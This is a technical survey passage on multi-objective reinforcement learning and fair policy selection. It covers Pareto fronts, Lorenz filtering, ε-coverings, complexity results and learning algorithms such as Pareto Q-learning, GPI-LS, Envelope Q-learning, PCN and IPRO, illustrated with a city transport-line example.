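Perny and colleagues describe a problem in which an agent makes N decisions in a row. Each decision awards a prize to group 1 or group 2, and the prizes are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With three decisions, the eight possible policies have the value vectors (0, 7), (1, 6), (2, 5), ..., (7, 0). All eight are Pareto-optimal because the two values always add up to 7, so one group can gain only if the other loses. Each further decision doubles the number of vectors, so N decisions give 2^N vectors, and twenty decisions give more than a million.

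The Lorenz filter keeps only two vectors for any N. With three decisions, these are (3, 4) and (4, 3). A Pigou-Dalton transfer of 2 points from group 2 to group 1 turns (1, 6) into (3, 4), and a similar transfer improves each of the other vectors that the filter removes.

The convex coverage set (CCS) also needs only two vectors here, but they are the most unequal ones, (0, 7) and (7, 0). One of them is best for any unequal weights, and all eight vectors tie when the weights are equal. A city that can't draw lots between the two policies therefore has no balanced option in this set.

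### A front that the Lorenz filter leaves intact

In a second construction, Perny and colleagues give group 2 a large head start and make each prize worth twice as much to group 2 as to group 1. With three prizes and a head start of 34, the value vectors are (0, 48), (1, 46), (2, 44) and so on to (7, 34). Group 1 is always worse off, so the Lorenz vectors run from (0, 48) and (1, 47) to (7, 41). Each extra point for group 1 lowers the total by one, so no Lorenz vector dominates another. All eight policies stay in the Lorenz set, and each further prize doubles their number.

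In the first construction, the better-off group loses one point for each point the worse-off group gains, so the change is a Pigou-Dalton transfer. In the second, the better-off group loses two points for each point gained, and people who favour equality can disagree about whether that is worthwhile. There, maximising the total selects (0, 48), max-min selects (7, 34), and the p-mean with p = 0.7 selects (4, 40).

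The transport example follows the same pattern. Going from line A to D, then to B, then to C, each step gives the worst-off group one more point and lowers the total by one. Perny and colleagues write that the Lorenz set is often much smaller than the Pareto front, but their second construction shows that this is not guaranteed. The Lorenz set is likely to be large where helping the worst-off group takes a lot from everyone else.

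### When the front stays small

Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, give four conditions that together keep the Pareto front manageable:

- every run ends after at most d steps
- all rewards are whole numbers within a fixed range of width R
- actions have no random effects
- later rewards count as much as earlier ones (γ = 1)

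Each objective can then take at most Rd + 1 different values. If two vectors differ in only one objective, the vector with the higher value in that objective dominates the other. With n objectives, the front therefore has at most (Rd + 1)^(n−1) vectors. For example, if ten decisions each award a single point to one of two groups, there are 1,024 policies but only 11 value vectors.

If any one of these conditions fails, the front can grow exponentially. For example, a discount factor of one half makes successive points worth 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which recreates the first construction of Perny and colleagues. If runs never end, even a single-state problem can have infinitely many undominated policies, because the agent can choose differently on each visit.

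Mandow and colleagues measured how randomness affects the number of undominated value vectors in a test problem where a submarine searches a grid for treasure while trying to make few moves. In the standard version, a grid with six columns has six such vectors. In their modified version, the submarine could move only right or down, and each move had a 20 per cent chance of going in the other of these two directions. Grids of one to six columns then had 1, 2, 6, 56, 3,542 and 34,243 undominated vectors, and the calculation for seven columns exceeded the 96-hour limit.

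To address this, they rounded the values during the calculation. Rounding to the nearest 0.02 left 143 vectors for six columns and hardly changed the *hypervolume*, the volume of objective space that a set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. It also let the calculation finish within the time limit for all ten columns. Rounding helped less in a second test problem, where the agent could return to earlier cells. On a five-by-five grid, the calculation finished within 12 hours only when they rounded to whole numbers.

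### Why deterministic policies are hard to find

A planner who doesn't need the whole front might ask a narrower question, such as whether some policy gives group 1 at least 17 points and group 2 at least 13. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives*, proved that this question is NP-complete for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. This means that a proposed policy is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

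The proof uses the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the target is 17. Chatterjee and colleagues turn each number into a prize that the agent awards to one of two groups, much as in the first construction above. The prizes add up to 30, so a policy can give group 1 at least 17 and group 2 at least 13 only if group 1 gets exactly 17. Here the agent can do this by awarding group 1 the prizes 3 and 14. A fast method for answering the planner's question would therefore also solve every subset-sum problem quickly, and computer scientists know of no method that does.

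The question is hard even with two objectives. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) also showed this for rewards that accumulate until the agent reaches a goal. Perny and colleagues report that deciding whether a deterministic policy can Lorenz-dominate a given vector is also NP-hard, so restricting the search to fair policies does not remove the difficulty.

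These results concern the worst case. Delgrange and colleagues approximated the fronts of 13 benchmark problems, even though these problems often had more than 10^10,000 deterministic policies and some had tens of thousands of states. They used mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear formula when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

Another narrow question is which policy has the highest total while guaranteeing group 3 a minimum share. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard for deterministic policies, but *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a polynomial-time method that gets as close as desired to the best total. The method works for one such requirement. If two groups each have a guaranteed minimum, even finding a deterministic policy that meets both is NP-hard.

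The problem is much easier for randomised policies. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that a planner can decide in polynomial time whether some randomised policy reaches a given vector.

### Covering the front within a tolerance

A planner who accepts a small loss for each group can replace an enormous front with a short list of policies. An *ε-covering* is a set of policies that covers every policy on the front to within a factor of 1 + ε for each group. A policy with values v covers one with values v′ if (1 + ε)vᵢ ≥ v′ᵢ for every group i.

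Among the eight lines, A covers F when ε = 0.1, because raising A's values by 10 per cent gives (11, 6.6, 2.2), which is at least F's (11, 3, 2) in every component. When ε = 0.2, A also covers G, and D covers E, so A, B, C and D cover the whole front. These four lines also form the Lorenz set, but this is a coincidence, since a covering does not favour equality.

A covering also limits the loss under any fairness criterion that never falls when a group gains and that scales in proportion when every group's value is multiplied by the same factor. The total, the p-means, the generalised Gini welfare function and priority weights all meet these conditions. With ε = 0.2, the best policy in the covering scores at least 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of the best score on the front. A city that gives priority to group 3 and no longer has E, for example, can still choose D, which scores 5.9, or 91 per cent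 of E's 6.5.

A planner could build a covering in three steps:

1. Divide the scale of each group at 1, 1 + ε, (1 + ε)² and so on. With ε = 0.1, the marks are at 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on. Together, the marks divide the space of value vectors into cells.
2. Keep one policy from each cell that contains any. Two policies in the same cell differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε for each group, so each covers the other.
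3. Number the intervals on each scale from lowest to highest and compare the remaining policies by these numbers. Delete every policy that is dominated in this comparison, since the policy that dominates it also covers it.

If all values lie between 1 and K, each scale has about log K / log(1 + ε) intervals. With n groups, the third step leaves at most one policy for each combination of intervals on n − 1 of the scales, so at most (log K / log(1 + ε))^(n−1) policies remain.

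The logarithm keeps this number small. In the first construction with 20 decisions, the front has 2²⁰ vectors, just over a million. Perny and colleagues calculate that 146 policies cover it with a tolerance of 10 per cent. With 40 decisions, the front would have about a trillion vectors, but the same formula gives only 291 policies.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (2000) that nearly every problem with several objectives has such a small covering. Chatterjee and colleagues applied this result to MOMDPs with discounted rewards and randomised policies. They showed that the size of the covering and the time to compute it are polynomial in the number of states and in 1/ε, but exponential in the number of objectives.

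In the transport problem, the range from 1 to 100 per cent divides into about 49 intervals at ε = 0.1. With three groups the limit is 49², about 2,400 policies, but with ten groups it is 49⁹, about 1.6 million billion. A real front may occupy only a tiny fraction of these cells, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### How linear programs search the grid

The three steps assume that the planner already has a list of policies, and making that list is the hard part. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that the planner can avoid making the list. At each corner of the grid, the planner either finds a policy that reaches the values there or confirms that no policy exceeds them by a factor of 1 + ε for every group. A covering can be built efficiently if and only if this task can be done efficiently.

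For randomised policies, a linear program provides the answer. Its unknowns are the *state-action frequencies* x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. They must satisfy one equation for every state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ p(s | s′, a) x(s′, a)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and p(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. In the equation, each visit to s is either a start there or an arrival from the previous state. Group i's value is the sum of rᵢ(s, a)x(s, a) over all states and actions, where rᵢ is that group's reward. The equations and the values are linear in the unknowns, so a standard solver can handle them in polynomial time. The policy chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions.

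Perny and colleagues use this program to cover the Lorenz set directly. They lay the grid over the Lorenz vectors, and most of its cells are empty because the running totals in a Lorenz vector never decrease. For three groups, values up to 10,000 and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the Lorenz grid has fewer than 190,000 cells, compared with over 900,000 in the ordinary grid.

For each cell, the program has to require that the k-th running total Lₖ, the sum of the k smallest values, reaches some minimum. This is awkward because the k smallest values are not known in advance. Letting the solver pick any k groups and requiring their sum to reach the minimum would not work, because it could pick groups with larger values. For line B, with values (7, 5, 4), it could pick 7 and 5, which sum to 12, although L₂ is 9.

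The solution is to use the *dual*, a second linear program with the same optimal value in which minimising becomes maximising:

Lₖ(v) = the maximum over t of kt − Σᵢ max(0, t − vᵢ)

For line B and k = 2, t = 4 gives 8 and t = 5 gives 10 − 1 = 9. No other t gives more than 9. The result is never higher than the true L₂, so if the solver finds a t whose result meets the minimum, L₂ meets it too. To make the term max(0, t − vᵢ) linear, the program replaces it with an extra unknown that must be at least 0 and at least t − vᵢ.

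If the city needs deterministic policies, the planner can add a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair and allow at most one action per state. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program, so the polynomial-time guarantee no longer holds.

### Timings and cover sizes

The planner can cover the Lorenz set either by covering the Pareto front first and then applying the Lorenz filter, or by searching the Lorenz grid directly. Perny and colleagues compared the two methods on random problems with 50 states, 5 actions and 3 objectives. They drew the rewards from the whole numbers 0 to 99, set γ to 0.9 and averaged the computation times over 10 runs.

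| Tolerance ε | By way of the Pareto front | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 265.7 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| 0.1 | 169.4 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 0.15 | 126.7 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 0.2 | 101.7 seconds | 4.2 seconds |

At a tolerance of 10 per cent, the direct search was about 35 times as fast, mainly because covering the Pareto front took so long. The ratio may differ in a city, where neighbourhoods' interests conflict more systematically than random rewards do.

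Perny and colleagues also computed coverings for their second construction with N = 30. Its formula gives 2²⁹ Lorenz-optimal vectors, more than 500 million, although their table prints 2³⁰. For two objectives, they gave a method that finds the smallest possible covering. It starts at one end of the front, keeps the most central policy that still covers that end, then moves to the first uncovered policy and repeats.

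| Covering | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto front, from the grid | 361 | 194 | 135 | 104 |
| The same after the Lorenz filter | 16 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Pareto front, smallest possible | 15 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Lorenz set, from the grid | 17 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Lorenz set, smallest possible | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At a tolerance of 20 per cent, the policy that gives the most to group 1, the worse-off group, covers the entire Lorenz set by itself. Its total is about five sixths of the highest total, which is just within the tolerance. The Lorenz set in this example therefore contains an enormous number of policies within a narrow range of values, and a council could inspect a good summary of it in minutes. The grid produces more policies than necessary, and Perny and colleagues left open how to find the smallest covering for three or more objectives.

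### Computing the exact front

More recent work returns to the exact front, mostly for randomised policies. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, use the front's geometry. The value vectors of all randomised policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Li and colleagues proved that two neighbouring corners almost always belong to policies that differ in only one state. The first construction of Perny and colleagues is an exception, because the policies at the two ends of its front differ in every decision.

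The algorithm finds one corner by solving a problem with a single reward. It then evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state, which means 200 policies for a problem with 50 states and 5 actions. It uses these to find which faces next to the corner belong to the front, moves to the new corners on those faces and repeats. In tests with 5 and 8 states and three objectives, it found every face of the front. The running time of a method that compares all deterministic policies, by contrast, rose exponentially with the number of actions.

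Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, proved similar results for problems that run indefinitely and are scored by average cost per step. They also showed that, for any criterion under which every improvement counts, the best randomised policy mixes no more deterministic policies than there are objectives. A city with three groups would therefore never need to mix more than three lines.

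The running time of the algorithm by Li and colleagues depends on the number of corners, which can be very large. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives problems with only two objectives in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial. For such problems, computing an ε-covering remains practical even when computing the exact front does not. The corners also omit policies such as lines B and C, so a city that must commit to one deterministic line needs a different method.

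The method in *Divide and Conquer* (2024) also works for deterministic policies, including those that use memory of earlier steps. It can find the front for any class of policies, given a search routine for that class, called a Pareto oracle. For deterministic policies, an exact oracle has to solve the NP-hard search problem described above, so the method is still slow in the worst case.

Nearly all these algorithms need a known model. The linear programs use the transition probabilities and rewards as coefficients, and the methods of Mandow, Li and Luo and their colleagues also calculate values from them. The sizes of the fronts and the existence of small coverings do not depend on whether the model is known. But an agent that learns by trial and error has only estimates of the value vectors, so the 10 per cent tolerance is not automatically guaranteed. Li and colleagues leave unknown models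 to future work and warn that policy evaluation errors could make the estimated front deviate from the true one.

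## How are the policies on a Pareto front learned?

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate value vectors from its own experience. With a single reward, it can use *Q-learning*. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a), its Q-value, of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each action, it moves this estimate part of the way towards

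r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. With several objectives, r and Q are vectors, and neither (7, 5, 4) nor (5, 5, 5), for example, is the maximum of the two. Every multi-policy method has to work around this problem, and some solutions rule out lines such as B and C from the start.

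### Storing sets of vectors

Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, replaced the maximum with a set. Their algorithm, *Pareto Q-learning*, stores a set of value vectors for each action in each state. When the agent takes action a in state s and reaches s′, the algorithm does the following:

1. It collects the vectors stored for all actions in s′ and deletes the dominated ones.
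2. It updates the average reward vector that action a has earned in state s.
3. It multiplies each remaining vector by γ and adds the average reward. The results are the new set for action a in state s.

Suppose the first move of a transport line gives each group 1 per cent, and the moves from the next cell lead to further returns of (6, 4, 3), (4, 4, 4) and (3, 3, 3). The algorithm deletes (3, 3, 3) and adds (1, 1, 1) to the other two, which gives (7, 5, 4) and (5, 5, 5). These are lines B and C, and both stay in the set.

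The algorithm stores the average reward and the future vectors separately so that it doesn't have to match old vectors to new ones. Ordinary Q-learning moves an old number gradually towards a new one. Updating a set this way would require matching each old vector to a new one, and this fails whenever a new vector appears or an old one becomes dominated.

It also lets the agent follow a chosen policy. If the city chooses line C, the agent starts with the target (5, 5, 5). After the first move, it subtracts the reward of (1, 1, 1) from the target and takes an action whose set contains (4, 4, 4). It repeats this until the end. If it instead picked any undominated action at each step, it could switch from one good policy to another and end with a dominated result.

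Van Moffaert and Nowé tested Pareto Q-learning on Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine problem from the previous section. Their version has ten treasures, with the more distant ones worth more, and its front has ten policies with dents between the two ends. Training with ten evenly spaced pairs of weights found only the two extreme policies. One fetches a treasure worth 1 in one move, and the other fetches a treasure worth 124 in 19 moves. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first but eventually found all ten policies. Its success depended partly on how the agent explored. The best rule in the long run treated all actions with at least one undominated vector alike. Two other rules, which preferred actions whose sets had a larger hypervolume or more undominated vectors, neglected some parts of the problem.

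The algorithm also handles actions with random effects by keeping a separate set of vectors for each possible next state. It combines vectors from these sets, weighting each by how often its state has occurred. But any vector in one set can be paired with any vector in another, so two sets of ten vectors give up to 100 combinations.

The stored sets are the main obstacle to using the algorithm on larger problems. It needs a table with an entry for every state and action, and each entry can grow as large as the front itself. Van Moffaert and Nowé designed it for problems with finite runs and finite fronts, and they left replacing the table with a neural network or similar approximation to future work. They also argued that the algorithm converges but gave no formal proof. Where it is feasible, the algorithm leaves the most options open because it aims for the whole front of deterministic policies.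 A city could still choose by any increasing criterion, including max-min, the generalised Gini welfare function (GGF) and priority weights.

### Training for one weighted sum after another

Fixed weights turn the reward vector into a single number, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find the best policy for those weights. This works because weighting the total return gives the same result as adding up the weighted rewards. Most other criteria lack this property. For example, Van Moffaert and Nowé point out that Q-learning with the Tchebycheff function is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

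Choosing which weights to train for is difficult because evenly spaced weights can produce the same policy several times and miss another that is best only within a narrow range. *Linear support* instead uses the policies found so far to choose each new set of weights. The method searches for *corner weights*, which are the points where the best known policy changes and the ends of the scale, where one group has all the weight.

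The table below shows linear support applied to the eight lines. To keep the example simple, groups 1 and 3 share all the weight and group 2 has none.

| Weight on group 1 | Best score so far | Best possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 12 | finds G |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | finds E |
| 0.375 (E and G tie) | 5.125 | 5.375 | finds F |
| 0.357 (E and F tie) | 5.21 | 5.21 | nothing better |
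| 0.5 (F and G tie) | 6.5 | 6.5 | nothing better |

The search stops after five trainings because no corner remains. At a weight of 0.357, B scores 5.07 and C scores 5.00, both slightly below the best score. If group 2 can also have weight, the search also finds A and D, but never B or C.

It is enough to check the corners because the gap between the best known score and the best possible score is largest at a corner. Between corners, the best known score changes along a straight line (or a flat surface, with more groups), while the best possible score curves upwards because it is the maximum of many such lines. So if there is no gap at any corner, there is none at any other weights.

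Linear support still has to choose which corner to try next. An earlier version, *optimistic linear support*, picks the corner with the largest possible improvement, but this estimate is often much higher than the actual improvement. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) proposes picking the corner with the largest guaranteed improvement. Its algorithm, *GPI-LS*, calculates this guarantee using generalised policy improvement (GPI), a way of combining existing policies. In each state, the combined policy takes the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values under any known policy. It can therefore follow one policy at first and another later, and its weighted return is at least as high as that of every policy it combines.

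The loop has five steps:

1. Train a policy that puts all the weight on the first objective.
2. Compute the corner weights of the current set and leave out those already finished.
3. At each remaining corner, calculate how much the combined policy gains over the best single policy, and choose the corner with the largest gain.
4. Train a new policy for these weights, starting from the best existing one.
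5. Add it to the set, delete policies that are no longer best for any weights, and return to step 2 until no corner remains.

Alegre and colleagues proved that the loop finds a complete convex coverage set (CCS) in a finite number of rounds if each round finds the best policy for its weights. If each round only comes within ε of the best score, the finished set is also within ε for every choice of weights. In a version of Deep Sea Treasure with 4,000 training steps per round, GPI-LS quickly reduced its largest loss over all weights to nearly zero. The optimistic version added poorly trained policies to its set, which led to wrong estimates of which weights needed more training and a worse final set.

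This loss only measures performance on weighted sums, so it would be zero for a set of A, D, E, F and G. That set is enough for a city that uses priority weights or accepts lotteries, but a city that must pick one line would be missing B and C as options.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) keeps linear support's search over corners but changes the learner to a multi-objective version of PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. This makes training more flexible, but the search still runs over weighted sums, so it still does not find the missing policies.

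### One network for all weights

Training a separate policy for each set of weights becomes impractical when the convex coverage set (CCS) is large. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), Yang, Sun and Narasimhan instead trained a single neural network that takes the state and the weights as input and returns a Q-vector for each action. After training, a user can enter any weights and immediately get the corresponding policy.

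Their algorithm is *Envelope Q-learning*. For weights w, it moves the network's output towards

r + γQ(s′, a\*, w\*)

where a\* and w\* are the action and the weights that maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′), the weighted sum of the network's output. The important detail is that the search covers other weights w′ as well as w itself. Suppose the agent is training for weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). For these weights, the network's current output corresponds to line D, which scores 5.9. For slightly different weights, its output already corresponds to line E, which scores 6.5 under the weights in question. An update that considered only the output for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) would stay with D, while the envelope update moves towards E.

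Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw random weights and let the agent act on them, with occasional random actions.
2. Store each state, action, reward vector and next state.
3. Draw a batch of stored steps and a batch of weights, and compute a target for every pair. This is possible because the reward vector does not depend on the weights.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its error.

Training starts by minimising the squared distance between the predicted and target vectors, so that the network learns to predict realistic returns, and gradually shifts to minimising the difference between their weighted sums. Yang and colleagues found the squared distance hard to minimise on its own, because the best vector can jump from one policy to another when the weights change slightly.

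They also proved that each exact update reduces the largest error in the weighted sums to at most γ times its previous value, so repeated updates converge to the best scores for all weights. The proof assumes that the algorithm can search all weights and store every Q-vector exactly. In practice, the algorithm searches only a batch of weights and the network approximates the vectors, so the guarantee does not apply.

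In one test, Yang and colleagues used a tree with 64 leaves, each holding a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients. The agent chose left or right at each fork. The researchers scored each method from 0 to 1 by how completely and precisely it recovered the best fruits. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987, compared with 0.914 for a similar network that used only the current weights in its updates. Both methods did worse with 128 leaves. Every fruit was best for some weights, and the researchers also modified Deep Sea Treasure so that its front had no dents. The tests therefore measure how well the method learns a CCS but include no policies like B and C.

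Yang and colleagues left optimistic linear support out of their tests with more than three objectives because they considered computing the corners intractable with that many objectives. However, Siddique and colleagues ran GPI-LS on a problem with seven objectives in their 2026 article on learning fair policies.

*PD-MORL* (2022) also trains one network for all weights but adds a measure of direction to the update, because the weights and the best Q-vector often point in similar directions. This is plausible for extreme weights. For example, weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) select line G with (12, 1, 1). It is less reliable for equal weights, which select A with (10, 6, 2) even though C points in the same direction as the weights. *PD-MORL* therefore adjusts the weights before it compares directions. It reports hypervolumes up to 78 per cent larger than those of earlier methods on simple problems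 and up to 25 per cent larger on simulated robots. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) found that *PD-MORL* needed less experience but more computation time than a method that trains many separate policies.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) is a recent example of this approach. But a network that takes weights as input and maximises the weighted sum of the objectives can learn at most the convex coverage set (CCS), however large the network is. Siddique and colleagues therefore replace the weighted sum in the envelope update with the generalised Gini function (GGF), which restricts training to one idea of fairness.

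### One network for all target returns

A planner who wants line C could also enter its returns, (5, 5, 5), and have the network select actions to achieve them. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) introduced PCN, an algorithm based on this idea. The network takes as input the current state, the return the agent should still collect and the number of steps it should take. It outputs a confidence score for each action.

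PCN avoids the problem of the missing maximum by not using Q-learning. It treats learning as a classification problem and gets its examples by relabelling past runs. If a run of 20 moves ended with (5, 5, 5), PCN turns it into 20 examples. The input of the first example is the starting cell, 20 moves left and a target of (5, 5, 5), and the label is the action the agent took there. If that action earned (1, 1, 1), the input of the second example is the next cell, 19 moves left and a target of (4, 4, 4), and the label is again the action the agent took. Even a poor run yields correct examples, because its actions are a way to reach the poor return used as the target.

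The examples only help if some of the runs are good, so PCN has to discover better returns as it goes:

1. The agent acts at random for the first few runs, and PCN relabels and stores them.
2. The network trains on the stored examples.
3. PCN picks one of the undominated returns at random and raises it for a single objective. The increase is random, up to one standard deviation of that objective among the undominated returns.
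4. The agent tries to reach this new target. After each step, PCN subtracts the reward from the target and reduces the number of remaining steps by one.
5. PCN relabels the new runs with the returns they actually achieved, deletes the least useful stored runs and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the undominated returns so far are those of B, C and D. The values for group 1 are then 7, 5 and 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. PCN might start from C and set a target of (6, 5, 5). No line achieves this, but the attempt may lead to a line the agent has not tried. PCN keeps the increase small because a network can usually handle targets slightly beyond its examples, whereas a target of (20, 20, 20) would give it little guidance.

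To decide which runs to delete, PCN first measures how far each return is from the nearest undominated one. It then checks the *crowding distance*, the gap between a return's neighbours on either side, summed over all objectives. If this distance is small, PCN doubles the penalty for being far from the front and adds a little more, so that it also removes duplicates. Without this rule, the memory could fill up with nearly identical runs, and the agent would keep aiming for similar targets and producing more runs like them.

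PCN can learn policies in the concave parts of a front because it doesn't rank policies by a weighted sum. In its best run on the original Deep Sea Treasure, it found all ten policies, while a method that trains separate policies with different weights found only the two at the ends of the front. Reymond and colleagues also created a test with two to nine objectives. An evolutionary method matched or beat PCN on the largest error anywhere on the front with up to four objectives, probably because PCN missed a few points, but PCN did clearly better with more than four.

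PCN aims for the whole Pareto front, so it leaves the same fairness criteria open as Pareto Q-learning, and it can handle much larger problems. However, it can't guarantee finding every policy on the front, and it has no examples of a policy that the agent never comes across. Michailidis and colleagues built their Lorenz method on PCN by changing which runs it keeps.

The main weakness of PCN is that it handles random outcomes poorly. Suppose one action gives two groups either (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal probability, and another always gives (6, 6). The runs that end in (10, 10) dominate the rest, so PCN takes (10, 10) as its target and learns to choose the risky action. That action averages only (5, 5), which is worse for both groups than the safe one. PCN makes this mistake because each relabelled example records the result of a single run, which may have been lucky, rather than the action's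 average result.

This may be one reason for PCN's weak results in the comparison by Siddique and colleagues. In a problem where resources reappear at random places, PCN collected fewer resources than the other methods. The problems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not establish that randomness was the cause.

A related approach learns from existing records without having the agent act in the environment. Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents for Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, collected 1.8 million demonstrations from simulated robots and trained networks that take the weights on the objectives and the desired return as input. These networks approximated the front well, but someone first had to train the policies that produced the demonstrations.

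### Searching the gaps

PCN raises its targets by random amounts and provides no measure of how much of the front is still missing. Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), the method in *Divide and Conquer*, searches more systematically. It gives a list of minimum values to the Pareto oracle mentioned in the previous section, which searches for a policy that exceeds all of them. Each answer lets IPRO rule out part of the space of value vectors.

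The search is easiest to follow with two groups, so consider only the values for groups 1 and 3. IPRO first trains one policy for each group alone. These are G with (12, 1) and E with (2, 7). Any other policy on the front must lie between them, with more than 2 for group 1 and more than 1 for group 3. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. IPRO asks the oracle for a policy above (2, 1). Suppose it returns B, with (7, 4).
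2. IPRO discards all vectors that B dominates. It also discards all vectors above (7, 4) for both groups, because the oracle would otherwise have returned a better policy. Two rectangles remain, one with more than 7 for group 1 and one with more than 4 for group 3.
3. IPRO asks for a policy above (2, 4), the lower corner of the second rectangle. Suppose the oracle returns C, with (5, 5).
4. IPRO asks for a policy above (5, 4), between C and B. None exists, so it closes this gap and moves on to the others.

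B and C now appear at the start of the search, although no weighted sum would select them. The oracle can find them because it scores policies with a version of the Tchebycheff function, which can select any policy on the front.

IPRO also bounds the error of its current set of policies at every stage. The upper corners of the remaining gaps limit how good an undiscovered policy can be, so the error is at most the largest distance from such a corner to the nearest known policy. The search stops when this bound falls below a tolerance τ. A planner who stops it earlier still gets a usable set and a bound on how far from complete it may be. None of the methods above gives such a bound for the whole Pareto front.

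If each objective's range is k times the tolerance, the search may need up to kⁿ − (k − 1)ⁿ calls to the oracle to meet this guarantee for n objectives. For shares that vary by 10 percentage points and a tolerance of 1 point, this is at most 271 calls for three groups, but about 6.5 billion for ten. Each call can require training a new policy. These are worst cases, and IPRO reduces the number in practice by trying the most promising gaps first.

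The guarantee also assumes that the oracle is reliable. A neural network may fail to find a policy that exists, and IPRO would then wrongly rule out the region containing it. If IPRO later finds a policy in a region it had ruled out, it repeats the affected part of the search, but it can't correct a mistake that no later policy reveals. In the experiments, IPRO matched or outperformed methods that depend on stronger assumptions about the problem or the shape of the front.

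A planner may not need to fill every gap in the front. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) uses a user's answers to direct the search towards the part of the front that the user cares about. In tests with 300 simulated users and artificial fronts of 30 vectors, the method found better options than a competing method within the first few questions. This saves work but loses part of the advantage of postponing the choice, because a user with other priorities would need a new search.

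Constraints can also be used to find policies in the dents. A planner can first train a few policies for fixed weights, pick those with the most empty space around them and continue training under minimum requirements. For example, training could start from line D, with (3, 8, 6), and raise group 1's share while keeping group 2 at 5 per cent or more and group 3 at 4 per cent or more. The best line under these conditions is B, but if both minimums are 5 per cent, it is C. The result depends on which minimums the planner tries, and training that changes a policy in small steps may get stuck before it reaches either line.

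Several recent methods also start from existing policies. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) finds the largest gaps in the current front and fine-tunes the policies around them. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) builds a front from the networks and stored experience of policies that were each trained for a single objective. This method would suit an organisation that has trained separate policies and later realises that it needs a compromise between them.

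### Comparing the methods

No method is best on every problem. Siddique and colleagues compared PCN, GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning in simulations of species conservation (two objectives), resource gathering (three) and web advertising (seven). The table gives the average hypervolume over five runs, with the number of non-dominated policies in brackets. Units differ between columns, so figures are comparable only within a column.

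| Method | Species conservation | Resource gathering | Web advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 (19.7) | 11.69 (6.0) | 10.17 (43.5) |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 (12.0) | 7.33 (43.0) | 10.44 (41.0) |
| Envelope | 2.35 (5.6) | 17.51 (19.8) | 10.55 (51.5) |

GPI-LS had the largest hypervolume in species conservation but the smallest in resource gathering. In web advertising, the differences in hypervolume between methods were smaller than the variation between runs of Envelope Q-learning. A method that finds more policies does not necessarily have a larger hypervolume. PCN found the most policies in species conservation and GPI-LS found the most in resource gathering, but each had the smallest hypervolume in that environment.

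More recent results for simulated robots are similarly mixed. In the benchmark table of *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), six of the nine hypervolumes for a walking robot are within 4 per cent of each other. The method with the largest hypervolume for the walking robot ranks third for a swimming robot.

A set's hypervolume is also a poor guide to whether it contains the best policy for a given fairness criterion. Measured from (0, 0, 0), the seven lines on the example's Pareto front have a hypervolume of 299. A method that returns only the CCS loses B and C, and with them the best lines for max-min and the harmonic mean, but its hypervolume is still 249, or 83 per cent of the maximum. Removing G lowers the hypervolume by only 1, even though G is the best line for a city that wants to put group 1 first. A planner who compares algorithms should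 therefore also check each set's best score under the fairness criteria the city is likely to consider.

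## How can training be restricted to fair trade-offs?

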